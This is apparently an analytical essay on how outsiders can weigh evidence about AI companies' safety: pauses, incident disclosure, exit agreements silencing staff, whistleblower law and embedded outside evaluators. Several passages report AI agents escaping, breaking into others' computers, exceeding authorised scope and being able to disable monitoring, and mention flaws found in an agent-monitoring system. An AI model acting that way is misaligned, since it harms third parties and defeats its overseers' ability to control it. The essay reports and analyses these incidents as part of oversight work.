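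The September pause was broader. OpenAI said it would halt other training, evaluation and use with outside tools for its most capable models until it was confident in additional safeguards. A pause without an end date could set OpenAI back far more than a two-week delay would. But OpenAI alone would decide when to resume, and outsiders could not see whether its computers were idle. Reports disagree about the cause. The Press Trust of India links the pause to the agent that contacted an outside chatbot, while the Associated Press links it to agents that had probed US government websites over the summer.

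GPT-6.1 Astra did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report relayed by Reuters. OpenAI held the model back, giving up the extra revenue that an improved model would have brought. But businesses do not want an agent that exceeds its instructions, so OpenAI also had a commercial reason to hold it back. The decision is therefore weaker evidence of trustworthiness than it would be if the model had endangered only people who were not customers.

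Anthropic announced at the end of August, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks. It had already disclosed three break-ins, so most companies in its position would have done something similar. Halting evaluations prevents more accidents, but it also means people learn about the models later.

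Withholding Mythos in April is the strongest evidence among these acts. Anthropic restricted the model three months before the Hugging Face attack, when no public disaster was pressuring it to act, and anyone could see that the model was not on general sale. Publicity and fear of lawsuits may still have played a part, but a less careful company would have found it much easier to release a model in April than to carry on as normal in August.

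Declining to pause is weaker evidence against a company than it first appears. Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident* estimates that removing any one company would slow AI development by less than 10%, because its researchers and funding would move to competitors. The 10% is a guess, but if it is roughly right, a company could care a great deal about safety and still refuse to stop alone. The post suggests that companies state publicly that they would slow down if all their competitors did, and lobby governments to arrange a joint slowdown.

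This argument applies to pauses meant to slow the whole industry. A company whose agents are breaking into other people's computers has a simpler reason to stop, since stopping prevents that harm whatever its competitors do.

### Why honest companies can look worse

A company that looks for its own failures and publishes them will get more bad headlines than one that does neither. Suppose that agents escape 40 times in a year at a careful company and 100 times at a careless one.

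| | Careful company | Careless company |
|---|---|---|
| Escapes in a year | 40 | 100 |
| Share it detects | 90% | 20% |
| Share of those it publishes | 100% | 25% |
| Published escapes | 36 | 5 |

The careful company had fewer than half as many escapes, but its published record looks seven times worse. To recover the true numbers, outsiders would have to divide each published figure by the share of escapes that became public, and they do not know that share.

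They can sometimes estimate it from incidents that other people discovered. Suppose victims and researchers independently find ten escapes at the careful company, and nine of them are already on its published list. The list seems to cover about 90% of escapes, so 36 published escapes suggest about 40 in all. If outsiders find 20 at the careless company and only one is on its list, the list seems to cover about 5%, so five published escapes suggest about 100. Ecologists use the same method to estimate how many fish live in a lake. The method works badly with small numbers, and it gives too low a total when the company and outsiders mostly notice the same dramatic cases.

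Nobody has published the matched lists needed to do this for OpenAI. But NPR reports that the figure of more than 80 is higher than OpenAI had disclosed publicly and higher than outside researchers had found. OpenAI had therefore searched its records more thoroughly than outsiders could, but had told the public less than it knew. It gave Bonta's office the higher number during an investigation, so this is weaker evidence of candour than a voluntary disclosure would have been.

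An outsider should judge the incident and its disclosure separately. The incident counts against the company's ability to control its models, but the disclosure counts in its favour to the extent that it could have kept quiet. The company deserves little credit for reporting something that the victim had already announced or that the law required it to report, as California's SB 53 now does for some serious incidents. It deserves more for revealing a failure that nobody else was likely to find, as OpenAI did when it reported that its agents could disable monitoring.

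Disclosure can also serve as advertising. Marcus cites a software engineer who thought OpenAI's first account of the attack read like marketing because it showed how powerful the company's models were. Mowshowitz rejects this reading, and the lawsuit supports him. Few companies would choose to advertise in a way that gets them sued, and Bonta used OpenAI's disclosures to build his case against the company.

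Bonta's use of those disclosures may lead other companies to disclose less. If publishing a failure costs a company $100 million in lawsuits and lost customers, and hiding it costs $500 million if someone finds out, hiding it is cheaper on average whenever the chance of discovery is below 20%. Bonta can reply that he is suing OpenAI for misleading the public and withholding information, not for what it disclosed. That will reassure other companies only if courts and customers treat those that report their own failures more leniently than those that hide them.

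Outsiders can apply the same correction to companies that have published little, including Google. They can ask whether the company monitors models by default during tests, how many test runs it carried out, how many agents reached systems they should not have, who noticed, and how long the victims waited to be told. A company that answers with figures, including embarrassing ones, gives better evidence of its trustworthiness than one that refuses to answer.

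## Weighing what employees and former employees say

Employees can sometimes disclose what their company won't, because they see decisions that leave no public trace, such as a refused request for chips or a safety test that managers cut short. When OpenAI launched GPT-4o in May 2024, outsiders could not tell from the launch how the testing had gone. Two months later, employees told the *Washington Post* that OpenAI had "squeezed" its safety tests to meet a date it had set itself. US senator Chuck Grassley, who has long campaigned against secrecy agreements, cited their account in a letter to Sam Altman (Grassley, 2024).

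Insiders can also be mistaken, resent a former boss or work for a competitor. Outsiders may hear only from the few who can take the risk of speaking.

### Questions to ask about a witness

An employee's job determines what they could have seen. Jan Leike led the team to which OpenAI had promised computing power, so he knew whether the team received it. CNBC reported that when he left in May 2024, he wrote that safety culture had "taken a backseat to shiny products". He was in a weaker position to make that judgement, because it covered the whole company, including teams he didn't run.

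Someone who gives up money or a career to speak is probably sincere. But people also make sacrifices for mistaken beliefs, so the sacrifice is much stronger evidence that a witness is honest than that the witness is right.

A witness may have a private reason to accuse a company. According to Fortune (2025), Todor Markov, a former OpenAI researcher who had moved to Anthropic, said in an April 2025 court filing that Altman had "directly lied to employees" about his part in OpenAI's exit practices. Markov's job at a competitor is a good reason to look for other evidence before believing him. He may still be right, though, and a false statement to a court carries more risk than an insult on social media.

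Corroboration helps only if it is independent, so six people who heard a story from the same colleague count as one witness. Documents are better evidence because their wording doesn't depend on anyone's memory or motives. For example, outsiders can check part of Markov's charge against contracts that Altman signed.

It also matters whether other people were free to speak. If one of 20 former employees criticises a company, the silence of the other 19 counts in the company's favour only if they could have spoken without losing much.

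### How OpenAI tied shares to silence

OpenAI paid its staff partly in units, a form of share, which vested over four years. Staff held these units through holding companies. Under an unusual condition about 50 pages into one such company's agreement (Aestas, LLC, 2023), anyone who left had 60 days to sign a general release of claims, or the company would cancel all their units, including the vested ones.

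A general release is a promise not to sue, and it doesn't by itself stop anyone from criticising a former employer. But the release that OpenAI (2024) gave departing staff also banned disparaging statements "reasonably calculated to harm OpenAI's reputation", with no end date. It required them to keep its terms secret from everyone except their lawyer, tax adviser, accountant and immediate family. Those who signed got only what they had already earned, and OpenAI could recover the units if they broke the agreement.

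*ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can't* (Piper, 2024) revealed the arrangement on 17 May 2024. One former employee, Daniel Kokotajlo, had refused to sign and said he had given up what would probably have been a huge sum. Another, Jacob Hilton, said he had signed "for no other reason than to avoid losing my vested equity", according to The Decoder. OpenAI later said it had never cancelled anyone's vested units, but Kokotajlo's refusal is still just as strong evidence of sincerity, because he expected the loss when he refused.

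In a second report, Vox described how OpenAI had pressured people who hesitated. In two cases it gave them seven days to sign. When one employee asked for two more weeks, a representative replied that not signing "could impact your equity". OpenAI told another, who had hired a lawyer, that he would be shut out of future share sales unless he signed. Because OpenAI was a private company, the sales it ran were usually the only way to turn units into cash, so this threat was nearly as serious as cancellation.

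### What OpenAI's leaders said they knew

Altman apologised the day after Piper's article. He wrote that OpenAI had never taken back vested equity and was changing its exit documents, and added, "i did not know this was happening and i should have". Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told staff that the provision dated from 2019 and that his team had noticed it about a month earlier.

The documents make both statements harder to accept. Vox found Altman's signature on the holding company's April 2023 documents. Kwon's name is on the 2024 exit letter, under which departing employees with vested units are "required to sign a release of claims agreement within 60 days" to keep them. When Vox asked whether the clauses had got into the holding company's documents without Altman's knowledge, OpenAI did not answer directly, and Kwon apologised for the distress.

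Altman's signature proves that he could have known about the clause, but chief executives sign long documents drafted by lawyers, and he may not have read this one closely. Either he knew and his apology was false, which would be a failure of integrity, or he had not learned the terms on which his company paid its staff, which would be a failure of ability. Markov's accusation that Altman lied remains unproven. Kwon's position is weaker, since the exit letter is short and states the condition plainly.

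### What OpenAI changed

On 23 May 2024 OpenAI wrote to former employees that it had not cancelled their vested units and would not. It removed the non-disparagement clause from its standard exit papers and released former staff from it, unless the clause also bound OpenAI not to disparage them. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Leaders Address Staff Concerns Over Equity, Johansson* (2024), this released most former employees from the clause.

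In the comments on the forum post *Non-disparagement canaries for OpenAI*, Piper wrote that every former employee she knew of who had signed after 2019 had received the release, except those with mutual clauses. She said that group included Ilya Sutskever and probably Anthropic's leaders, so some of the people who know most about OpenAI's early years may still be bound. A former employee noticed that the release allowed criticism of OpenAI but still seemed to forbid mentioning that the agreement had ever existed. The company gave permission to mention it when the employee asked.

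AP's *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate the company's non-disclosure agreements with employees* reports that anonymous whistleblowers asked the Securities and Exchange Commission in July 2024 to examine whether OpenAI had illegally restricted staff from raising concerns. The 2024 release only partly supports their complaint. It expressly allowed former employees to give information to government agencies, but it required them to give up any money they might receive if an agency pursued a claim on their behalf. A person with a week to sign might not have read far enough to learn that they could talk to a regulator. Grassley asked OpenAI for its revised agreements and for the number of employees who had requested permission to contact federal authorities. His questions and the complaint are not findings that OpenAI broke the law.

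Other companies have used similar clauses. Anthropic acknowledged in July 2024 that it had put non-disparagement terms in severance agreements. It said it had never tied them to vested shares, was removing them, and would not enforce them against anyone who raised safety concerns. In March 2025 Meta won an emergency arbitration order that stopped Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former policy director, from promoting a memoir critical of the company, because her severance agreement forbade disparagement. Meta called the book a mix of old claims and false accusations. The clause did not stop her from testifying to a Senate subcommittee the following month.

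### Why silence is weak evidence of satisfaction

When Sutskever resigned in May 2024, he wrote that he was confident OpenAI would build AI that was "both safe and beneficial". He had already accused Altman of lying in the memo that he described under oath 17 months later. He may have changed his mind in between, but his farewell message did not disclose the accusation.

An example with invented numbers shows the effect of a ban on criticism. Suppose 10% of the people who leave a careful company have serious safety concerns, compared with 60% at a careless one. If they are free to speak, half of those with concerns voice them publicly. If they would lose their shares for breaking a ban on criticism, only 5% do.

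| What outsiders observe | If the company is careful | If it is careless | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| One leaver stays silent, free to speak | 95% | 70% | 1.36 |
| One leaver stays silent, under the ban | 99.5% | 97% | 1.03 |
| All 20 leavers stay silent, free to speak | 36% | 0.08% | About 450 |
| All 20 leavers stay silent, under the ban | 90% | 54% | 1.7 |

When former employees can speak freely, the silence of 20 of them is strong evidence in the company's favour, although the figure of 450 overstates its strength because colleagues influence each other. The same silence provides almost no evidence under the ban. A ban also deprives a careful company of favourable evidence, which gives it a reason not to impose one.

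The assumption that half of worried people speak when they are free to probably overstates how many do. Piper wrote that the overwhelming majority of those whom OpenAI released did not comment publicly right away. A former employee with ties to METR had signed the release and said that fear of losing money had never affected their decisions. They thought that confidentiality agreements, which cover anything a person saw at work, had kept more people quiet. AI companies could also be less willing to work with a critic, or make life harder for the critic's former colleagues, and many researchers wanted to remain neutral experts. Releasing former employees did not remove any of these reasons for silence.

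The forum post suggests how people can still learn something from silence. If Bob and Joe both announce that OpenAI has released them, and Alice says nothing, people have more reason to suspect that she is still bound. The former employee with ties to METR also liked Paul Christiano's idea that a company could mark certain public statements and let employees attach anonymous, public corrections. A promise to pause at a certain level of danger would be a good statement to mark. If nobody corrected it, that would be some evidence that the promise was credible, provided staff trusted the anonymity. Christiano now sits on the board of OpenAI's Foundation, so outsiders can ask whether he will propose the idea there.

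### The "right to warn" letter of 2024

In June 2024, 13 current and former employees published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven were from OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind, according to Time, and six of the 13 stayed anonymous. Engadget reported that the signatories asked AI companies not to retaliate against staff who raise safety concerns, to support anonymous reporting of risks, to allow open criticism, and to stop using agreements that prevent it. OpenAI replied that it agreed "rigorous debate is crucial" and would keep talking to governments and other groups.

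The letter is mainly evidence about the industry, because its demands apply to every AI company. It bears more directly on OpenAI than on the others, since most of the signatories had worked there and OpenAI's contracts showed the problem they described. The lack of signatories from Meta and xAI is only weak evidence in favour of those companies, because their staff may have had fewer complaints or less freedom to make them.

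### "Pacing the Frontier"

A much larger group signed *Pacing the Frontier* on 28 July 2026. The statement asked the US government to support international work on tools that could slow AI development if that became necessary. A copy of the list from that day has 1,134 signatories, 267 of them anonymous (akrolsmir, 2026, *Pacing the Frontier*). The total had passed 1,200 by the next day (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*), and the blogger Simon Willison later gave it as 1,324.

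Employees who signed the appeal to Washington were agreeing with their bosses and took little risk, so their signatures were not a revolt. The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* lists Dario Amodei and two other Anthropic co-founders among the signatories, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, also signed. Altman said that OpenAI had helped shape the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

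The letter shows that many people who build these systems think the world may need to slow down. But it doesn't help outsiders tell a trustworthy employer from an untrustworthy one, since staff at either kind of company could sign it. If the government later proposes a way to pace development, outsiders can check whether the executives who signed the letter support the proposal.

Almost a quarter of the signatories stayed anonymous even though their employers approved of the letter, so anonymity does not prove that someone fears retaliation. The share was higher for the 2024 letter, which criticised employers: six of its 13 signatories were anonymous. However, 13 people are too few for a firm comparison.

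### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, after three years of research there and at OpenAI. According to Nolan's *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (2026), he wrote that AI companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that his post drew more than 115 million views within days.

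Coxon left two months before any of his equity would have vested, and told Axios that he no longer had "anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation". The company was about to list its shares, so he probably gave up a lot of money, which is good evidence that he meant what he said.

But Coxon was mostly warning about a danger that all the leading companies share. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, points out that others had said much the same before. Coxon's post reached a huge audience, but that isn't evidence that he was right. Outsiders would have learned more about Anthropic's conduct from a specific claim they could try to check, such as that the company had ignored a particular test result.

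PBS's *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026) reports that Coxon, who had worked at both Anthropic and its rival, accused the two companies of concentrating on beating each other. Anthropic presents itself as the more careful of the two. Coxon is one of the few people who can compare them from the inside, so his view counts modestly against that claim. According to an AI-generated summary in OECD's *Anthropic Researcher Resigns, Warns of Existential AI Risks* (2026), Anthropic's alignment lead partly agreed with him and acknowledged that the company had no clear solution for keeping very powerful AI in line with human values. If the summary is accurate, a senior employee who stayed has corroborated the danger, though not the charge that Anthropic is acting recklessly.

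### Legal protection for AI staff

California's SB 53 has protected some AI employees since January 2026. The European Union's general whistleblower directive has covered breaches of its AI Act since August 2026.

| | California's SB 53 | EU directive |
|---|---|---|
| Who has protection | Employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents | Employees, former employees, contractors, job applicants and shareholders |
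| What they can report | A specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of SB 53 | Breaches of the AI Act |
| Whom they can tell | The attorney general, federal authorities, or people in the company who can act on the report | The company or public authorities, and in some cases the public |
| What companies must provide | At large developers, an anonymous channel with monthly updates to the person who reported | With 50 or more workers, a channel with a response within about three months |

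SB 53 sets a high threshold for catastrophic risk, which it defines as a risk that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. A safety tester can also report that her company is ignoring its published framework, because ignoring it breaches SB 53. SB 53 doesn't cover her colleague in sales, but he may still be protected by California's general whistleblower law, which covers any employee who reasonably believes that the employer is breaking the law.

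SB 53 would not protect either of them for posting the same facts on social media, because the public is not on its list of recipients. European rules protect people who go public if they reported the problem first and nobody took proper action in time, or if the danger is imminent. Those rules also stop employers from removing these rights by contract, but an American working in San Francisco would probably struggle to enforce them.

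These laws give little protection to employees who report a broken voluntary promise. For example, if a company gave its safety team far less computing power than it had promised, an employee who revealed this might have no special protection under either law, unless the promise was part of a framework or other rule that the law enforces.

### What companies publish about their reporting policies

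OpenAI published its policy on raising concerns in October 2024, five months after Piper revealed the exit agreements. In summer 2025 the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index found that, of seven companies, only OpenAI had published its whistleblowing policy in full. In the Winter 2025 edition, the institute credited Anthropic and Google DeepMind with sharing more details of their policies in its company survey, and noted that Anthropic had promised to release a public version.

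The survey relied on the companies' own answers. A company can describe a generous policy to an assessor while its contracts with staff contain different terms, as the fine print in OpenAI's exit papers once did. A published policy is better evidence because employees can hold the company to it and former employees can contradict it. It should state whether it covers contractors and people who have left, whether it overrides confidentiality agreements, and whether a report about the chief executive goes to someone the chief executive cannot dismiss. Figures on how many reports staff made and what happened next would show whether anyone uses the policy.

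### Who leaves, who stays and how many

The most worried employees are more likely to resign, as are those who have lost an argument or found a better job. The opinions of people who leave may therefore be gloomier than those of the colleagues who stay. This self-selection is less of a problem with documents. The wording of OpenAI's exit letter, for example, was the same whoever leaked it.

Current employees are also a selected group. Many hold shares worth millions, and OpenAI's staff were about to sell theirs when they demanded Altman's return in 2023. Employees may share their leaders' belief that a careful company must keep up with careless ones, since people who reject it have less reason to join and more reason to leave. An internal survey that found strong support for a company's safety decisions would partly reflect who had chosen to work there.

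Global News' *Anthropic AI safety researcher quits, says the ‘world is in peril’* described Mrinank Sharma's 2026 resignation as the latest in "a wave of departures" over safety and ethics. Whether the departures were a wave depends on how many people normally leave. SignalFire, a venture capital firm, estimated in 2025 that about 80% of the people Anthropic hired were still there after two years, compared with 78% at Google DeepMind, 67% at OpenAI and 64% at Meta. If safety staff leave at the same rate as everyone else, a team of 30 would lose about three people a year at Anthropic and five at OpenAI. Six departures in a year would then be about twice the usual number at Anthropic but close to normal at OpenAI.

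OpenAI's higher rate might reflect unhappy staff or better offers from competitors, and we can't tell which from the figures. Comparing safety researchers with other technical staff at the same company would be more useful, because competitors try to hire both. If safety researchers left twice as fast, and several independently gave the same reason, that would be much stronger evidence than one widely read resignation.

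## Using outside evaluators, auditors and regulators

An independent evaluator is an outside body that examines a company's models or practices and reports on them. Evaluators can see for themselves what happens inside a company, which outsiders can only guess at from staff turnover figures. Since September 2026, both Anthropic and OpenAI have agreed to let evaluators work inside the company. How much outsiders should believe the resulting reports depends largely on terms the companies negotiated themselves.

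### Five questions about an outside report

1. Who chose the evaluator? A company will tend to pick one it expects to get on with, and evaluators who want to be invited back know this.
2. Who pays? Look for other business between the two as well as the fee.
3. What could the evaluator see? Testing a finished model can't show whether managers ignored a warning about it.
4. Can it publish without the company's consent? If the company can remove passages, find out whether readers will at least know that it did.
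5. What happens after a bad result? A regulator may be able to fine the company or stop a release. Otherwise, the company decides.

An invented example shows how much access matters. Suppose an evaluator with full access would find a serious hidden problem 80% of the time, while one with narrow access would find it 20% of the time. Each would raise a false alarm at 5% of sound companies. A clean report from the first has a likelihood ratio of 95/20, or 4.75, and raises a 50% estimate that the company is sound to 83%. A clean report from the second has a ratio of 95/80, or about 1.2, and raises the estimate to only 54%. If the company can also block bad reports, outsiders should worry when it announces an evaluation and no report follows.

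### An experiment with auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence on how these terms affect honesty comes from environmental audits of factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. The state required heavily polluting plants to commission an audit every year, and each plant hired and paid its own auditor. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and colleagues worked with the state's regulator to test a different arrangement. They randomly divided 473 plants into two groups and followed them for two years.

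Plants in one group carried on as before. For the other group, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central pool. A second team then repeated a random sample of the auditors' readings, a procedure called back-checking. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants broke the limit for particles in smoke, when about 59% did. Under the new one, auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. The improvement held when the researchers compared reports by the same auditor under both systems, so it didn't depend on finding more honest auditors. The plants also cut their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely the readings vary), and the dirtiest plants cut it most. Plants had good reason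 to cut pollution because the regulator could order them to close.

The researchers introduced most of the changes together, so the experiment can't show how much each one contributed.

| | Gujarat's reformed audits | AI evaluators in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses | Chance | The company |
| Who pays | A central pool | Anthropic pays Accenture, while METR relies on donations |
| Second check | A random sample of readings | None as a matter of routine |
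| Standard | Legal limits on pollutants | Mostly the company's own thresholds |
| After a bad result | Regulator could penalise the plant | Usually the company decides |

AI evaluators need the goodwill of the company they examine, which was also the main weakness of Gujarat's old audit system. Random assignment would be harder in AI because few organisations can do the work, but even a pool of five would stop a company from choosing its favourite. Back-checks would be easier to arrange. A second evaluator, bound by the same confidentiality rules, could repeat a random sample of the first one's tests.

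### The terms at Anthropic

In his essay of 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei promised that Anthropic would have embedded evaluators, who work inside the company. Six days later Anthropic named the first, Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*, Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in the work over five years. Anthropic is funding Accenture directly but said the funding should eventually come from "pooled or government sources", which would make the arrangement more like Gujarat's reform.

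On the same day, more than 100 AI researchers published a letter setting minimum conditions for evaluators' independence. They wrote that AI companies should not own or govern an evaluator, do other significant business with it, or make its payment depend on its findings. Accenture appears not to meet the condition on other business, because it announced a partnership with Anthropic in December 2025 to sell Claude-based services to businesses.

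METR, the group that investigated the Hugging Face attack, has a stronger claim to independence. According to METR's *Featured Research*, AI companies don't pay it for its evaluations but do give it free use of their models. In August it announced $71 million in new commitments from donors (METR's *Updates*). David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, has questioned its independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. The field is small. METR grew out of a research centre founded by Paul Christiano, who has since served on oversight bodies at both Anthropic and OpenAI.

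The right to publish was the hardest term to settle. Amodei had said that evaluators should publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI had promised "editorial independence". But as late as 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI were both seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish, according to two unnamed people cited in The Indian Express's *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all its discussions. OpenAI said it was asking only to redact confidential information, not to approve whole reports.

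Ten days later Anthropic published terms much closer to Amodei's promise. Six METR employees now have office space, company hardware and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They can't see customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture. Anthropic can't veto their findings, but it can require redactions within narrow categories. METR can publicly object to a redaction without revealing what it covers. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* adds that Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with the six as they would with a colleague, and that METR keeps the team's work separate from its other projects.

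Anthropic gives outside evaluators one of three tiers of access, and METR has the highest. Evaluators in the middle tier see less than METR but, like METR, can publish without approval. Those in the lowest tier need Anthropic's permission to publish. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological threats, is in the lowest tier and is reviewing one chapter of Anthropic's August risk report. Readers who see that Anthropic has had "independent evaluation" should therefore check the evaluator's tier.

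### The terms at OpenAI

METR and another non-profit, Redwood Research, each sent one researcher to OpenAI for three weeks in July and August. They found several weaknesses in OpenAI's system for monitoring its agents. OpenAI said it had fixed those affecting its main safeguards, but the evaluators had not checked the fixes. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary. The evaluators could not disclose where OpenAI had redacted it.

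Altman promised in September that evaluators would get "employee-like access". On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations.

- **Apollo Research** will spend four months examining whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice.
- **METR** will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning.
- **Transluce** will spend six weeks assessing the quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests.
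- **Goodfire** will study the internal workings of models during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

These evaluators are capable and do useful work, but they won't have the access that employees have. None of them can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, according to Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, who is quoted in *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (NPR, on Boise State Public Radio's site, 2026). If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance approaches Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before discussing anything substantive, so an employee with a complaint about managers could hardly approach Apollo in confidence.

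Apollo also can't publish what it learns from staff unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo may tell readers so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. These terms, which thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* quotes, at least let readers see where evidence is missing. Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, and OpenAI acknowledges that METR's task is narrower than the one METR proposed.

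OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluation, that it expects to deepen these relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to more employees. Tomek Korbak was OpenAI's technical contact for the outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack until the company fired him and two other safety researchers. He called Altman's promise "an awkward overpromise that the company wants to quietly walk back." Korbak has a grievance, but readers can check his main point by comparing Altman's words with the published terms. The commitment to "employee-like access" is so far unfulfilled.

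ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI as saying the programme supports its commitments under the White House accord. Those commitments are a much easier standard to meet than Altman's.

Google and Meta have also accepted some outside scrutiny. Along with Anthropic and OpenAI, they gave METR access to their most capable internal models for a pilot study in February and March, described in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). xAI did not take part, although it has given METR access to models for other work.

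### Whether Anthropic is moving twice as fast

On 5 November, the outside evaluator METR published a study of how quickly Anthropic improves its models. The Los Angeles Times article on Anthropic's listing treated the study as one of the new embedded evaluations. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said the study was separate from those evaluations and had begun well before them.

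METR worked with Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. It saw internal surveys, figures on computing power and test scores for unreleased models, and held about 15 interviews. It concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. On Anthropic's own index of test scores, progress since October 2025 was 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, with a lot of uncertainty.

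In September Anthropic had said that it saw no sustained doubling attributable to AI. That statement and METR's claim can both be true, because METR compared the present with the past, whatever caused the change, while Anthropic was describing only the part that AI had caused.

Suppose Anthropic's models used to gain 10 points a year and now gain 20. If AI accounts for 80% of the extra 10 points, it adds 8, and the models would have gained 12 without it. Progress is then 20/12, or about 1.7, times as fast as it would be without AI, so METR's central estimates are compatible with Anthropic's statement. If the models instead gained 30 points a year and AI still accounted for 80% of the increase, the figure would be 30/14, or about 2.1, and Anthropic's statement would be wrong.

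| Source | What it compares | Result |
|---|---|---|
| METR, November | Progress now and before October 2025, from any cause | About 2 times (1.3 to 3) |
| Anthropic's August risk report | Research with and without AI | Less than 2 times |
| Anthropic's Haiku 5.5 system card | Progress now and earlier, without the newest internal models | 1.7 times |
| Informal polls of Anthropic staff | Their own productivity with and without AI | About 12 times |

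The August figure comes from Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). METR considered the staff polls very weak evidence because people answered them with little effort and because speeding up a researcher doesn't speed up the whole company equally. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher writing in a personal capacity, used the amount of code Anthropic produces to estimate that AI coding tools alone had more than doubled a researcher's output, though some of his colleagues disagree. His estimate concerns individual researchers, so it doesn't contradict Anthropic's statement about the company either.

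Anthropic's statements could be accurate and still lead readers to underestimate how much its AI development was accelerating. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR read both the public and private versions of the August risk report and concluded that the public one "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring". The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR's data included three unreleased models that finished training between July and October. Timing therefore explains part of the difference, since Anthropic had less evidence in August than METR had in November.

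The distinction matters because Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has a threshold for dramatic acceleration. Ajeya Cotra of METR wrote that, from her reading of the report and the policy, Anthropic appeared to have crossed it already. McCandlish said the company would publish its own analysis of where it stands against the policy. Outsiders can then see whether Anthropic applies the threshold as written or defines acceleration in a way that puts the company below it.

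METR's finding has weaknesses. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate progress, and the earlier period may have been unusually slow. Readers also can't examine most of the best evidence, because Anthropic redacted it from a report of about 100 pages. The study's terms let Anthropic redact anything, but METR could disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether a conclusion depended on it (thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but said that explaining exactly what drives the speed-up would be commercially damaging and would show others how to go faster.

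That is a reasonable argument for keeping the details from the public, but not from a second evaluator or a legislature. thezvi suggests that Congress subpoena the full version.

Anthropic deserves some credit for letting METR publish the result two weeks before Anthropic's listing, while its chief executive was calling for a slowdown. But the sacrifice may have been small, since investors could well pay more for a company that improves twice as fast.

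### What the law requires now and later

Most of these arrangements are voluntary, and a company could end them. Only a few laws give outsiders a right to look.

| Measure | Status in November 2026 | What it provides |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act's rules on general-purpose models | In force, with enforcement since August 2026 | The European Commission can demand information, examine models and impose fines |
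| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Large developers must disclose how far they used outside evaluators |
| Illinois's audit requirement | From 2028 | Annual audits |
| California's auditor registry | To come | A public list of AI auditors |
| White House accord | Signed in September 2026, voluntary | Promises of internal controls and outside review |

The European Commission has the strongest powers. If a company's documents don't show whether it complies, or if a model may pose a systemic risk, the Commission can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can also request access to the source code, order a company to reduce a risk or withdraw a model from the European market, and fine the company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission chooses the experts, and the company can't end the examination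 as it could with evaluators it had invited. But the Commission has had these powers for only a few months, and they won't worry companies much if it rarely uses them.

Companies that signed the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice also agreed to bring in independent evaluators for their riskiest models, with some exceptions. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI signed that chapter, while Meta did not.

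California's SB 53 is weaker on this point because a company can comply by disclosing that it used no outside evaluator. California's registry could help the public see who audits AI companies, but it doesn't require a company to hire an auditor or prevent it from choosing the most lenient one.

Illinois will go further by making audits compulsory. If developers choose and pay their auditors, Illinois will have the same system that failed in Gujarat. The state could avoid the worst of those failures by assigning auditors itself or repeating a sample of their checks.

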